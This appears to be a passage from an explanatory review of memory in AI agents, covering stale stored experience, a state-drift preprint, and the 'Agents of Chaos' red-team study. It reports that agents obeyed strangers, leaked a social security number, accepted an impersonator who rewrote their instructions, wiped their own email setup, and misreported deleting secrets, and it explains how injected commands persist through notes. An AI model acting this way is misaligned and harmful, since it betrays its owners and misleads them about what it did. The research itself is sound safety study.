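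The invoice agent would face an equivalent problem if the bank silently switched from euros to cents. An agent with a note to enter 480 for a 480-euro invoice would pay the supplier 4.80 euros and report the invoice as paid.

These results are for experience kept in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also ran tasks that agents could almost never complete without information from an earlier session. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 points when it stayed in the conversation, but by 20 to 30 points when they moved it to a memory file, a set of retrieved notes or a saved script. The researchers did not test why, but the notes may do less harm because they contain less detail or because agents with notes check the documentation more often.

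With complete documentation, a notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised success to 99% when it came with the request, but lowered it to 29% when it was in the system prompt. The instruction made almost no difference when the documentation lacked the answer. Having the agent read back the saved result after each change raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it, but more than doubled the number of model calls compared with an agent whose experience was current. The invoice agent could likewise look up each payment after making it, although the wrong amount may have left the account by then.

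The services in these tests were small and artificial, and the researchers designed every change to be silent. They did not test services that reject unknown fields, which would at least return an error.

*State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026), a January preprint, measures the gap between an agent's notes and the world directly. At each step t, D(t) is the share of facts about the environment that are missing from the agent's written account or wrong in it. The total over a task of T steps is

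Δ = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T)

If one of four facts is wrong for eight steps, D is 0.25 at each step and Δ is 2.

The preprint compares an agent that keeps a short account with one that keeps more of its earlier text. Both agents went wrong at the same step and stayed wrong to nearly the same degree, so more context did not help. The author concludes that natural language is a structurally poor way to represent the state of the world.

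The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The preprint attributes the gap to changes in the environment that the agent never observed, and no record of the past, in any format, can contain a change that nobody reported. If the owner removes a supplier from the approved list on Wednesday without telling the agent, a complete transcript of Monday and Tuesday won't show the change, but a new lookup will. The experiment also used only one small model, Gemma 2B, on two toy tasks.

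### Stored commands and stored manners

An injected command can normally affect an agent for only one session. If the agent copies it into a note, the command can affect the agent again every time the harness retrieves that note. A model that has ignored the command once will probably ignore it again, though it may be more likely to follow text from its own notes than text from outside.

Information that agents store can affect their later actions. When Xu and colleagues had agents save harmless details, such as the members of a review panel, their first attempts at the later task used the right details in at least 95% of runs. A harness that tracks sources could keep the label "from an email" on any note based on an email.

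It is less clear whether stored history also carries persona drift forward. In a study by Atif and colleagues, few of the simulated people drifted, even though each conversation began with a summary of earlier ones. So summaries don't necessarily make drift build up, at least over a few short conversations.

Working habits seem to pass from a history to the agent that reads it. Xu and colleagues wrote some of the earlier tasks themselves and included a step in which the agent checked its result. Agents given these histories checked their own results in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after a task they had done themselves. Checking is a good habit, but an agent might pick up a careless one the same way. These histories were full transcripts, and a short note might convey less about how the work was done.

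### Agents with memory in a live setting

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying out and attacking agents that had persistent memory, email, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes the results. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, operating instructions and user profile in text files that it loads on every turn. It also keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs. The agents could edit all of these files, including their own instructions.

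The abstract counts eleven representative case studies, though the full account numbers sixteen, some of them attacks that failed. These four show most clearly an agent obeying the wrong person or repeating itself:

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. One handed over a list of 124 emails. |
| 3 | An agent refused to reveal a social security number but then passed on the full email that contained it. |
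| 4 | Two agents replied to each other for about an hour after an outsider told each to answer the other. |
| 8 | An agent accepted a stranger who had copied the owner's display name, then deleted its memory files at his request. |

The failures in cases 2 and 3 don't depend on long-term memory, since the agents' mistakes about whose requests to obey occurred within a conversation. In case 4, the agents were following an instruction, so the repetition is partly another example of obeying the wrong person. A better example of repeated error occurred during setup, when an agent kept answering emails it had already answered. The researchers first had it devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually told it to answer only unread messages, which relies on the mailbox's record of what the agent has read.

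Case 8 shows harm from both missing and persistent memory. When the stranger first changed his display name, the agent noticed that his user ID had not changed and refused his requests. He then opened a private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation, and it believed him. He changed the agent's name and gave it new instructions. On every turn, the harness loads the files that store the agent's name and instructions, so changes to them last beyond the conversation in which they are made.

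The agents' reports were also inaccurate. In case 1, an agent wiped its own email setup to protect an outsider's secret and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. In case 7, an agent removed people's names from its memory file, but they remained in the current session's context. Deleting information from an agent's memory therefore requires knowing every place that holds a copy.

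Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often. The participants were trying to cause trouble, and the set-up went against OpenClaw's own security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. The study also had no matching agents without memory, so it cannot show how much memory added to the risk.

### If the model learned in its weights

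Training could put the bank's date format into the model, so the harness wouldn't have to retrieve a note and the lesson would take up no room in the context. DeLoop also uses training, and reduces loops by training a model on its own recoveries. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) combines memory and training on reasoning problems. The model explores with a memory of its earlier attempts, and is trained on its own output (self-distillation), which is meant to preserve the benefit once the memory is gone.

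Knowledge in the weights also goes out of date. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote code using functions that newer software had abandoned, and in which researchers had trouble updating models when functions changed. The owner can delete a mistaken note in seconds but can't remove a mistaken lesson from the weights the same way, because no single line holds it.

Training is also a poor way to handle facts that matter only briefly, such as which invoices the agent paid this morning or the owner's instruction to hold the printer's bills until they have spoken. The harness would still have to supply these as text. A supplier's email would arrive in the same stream of tokens, and the model would still have to work out who wrote it.
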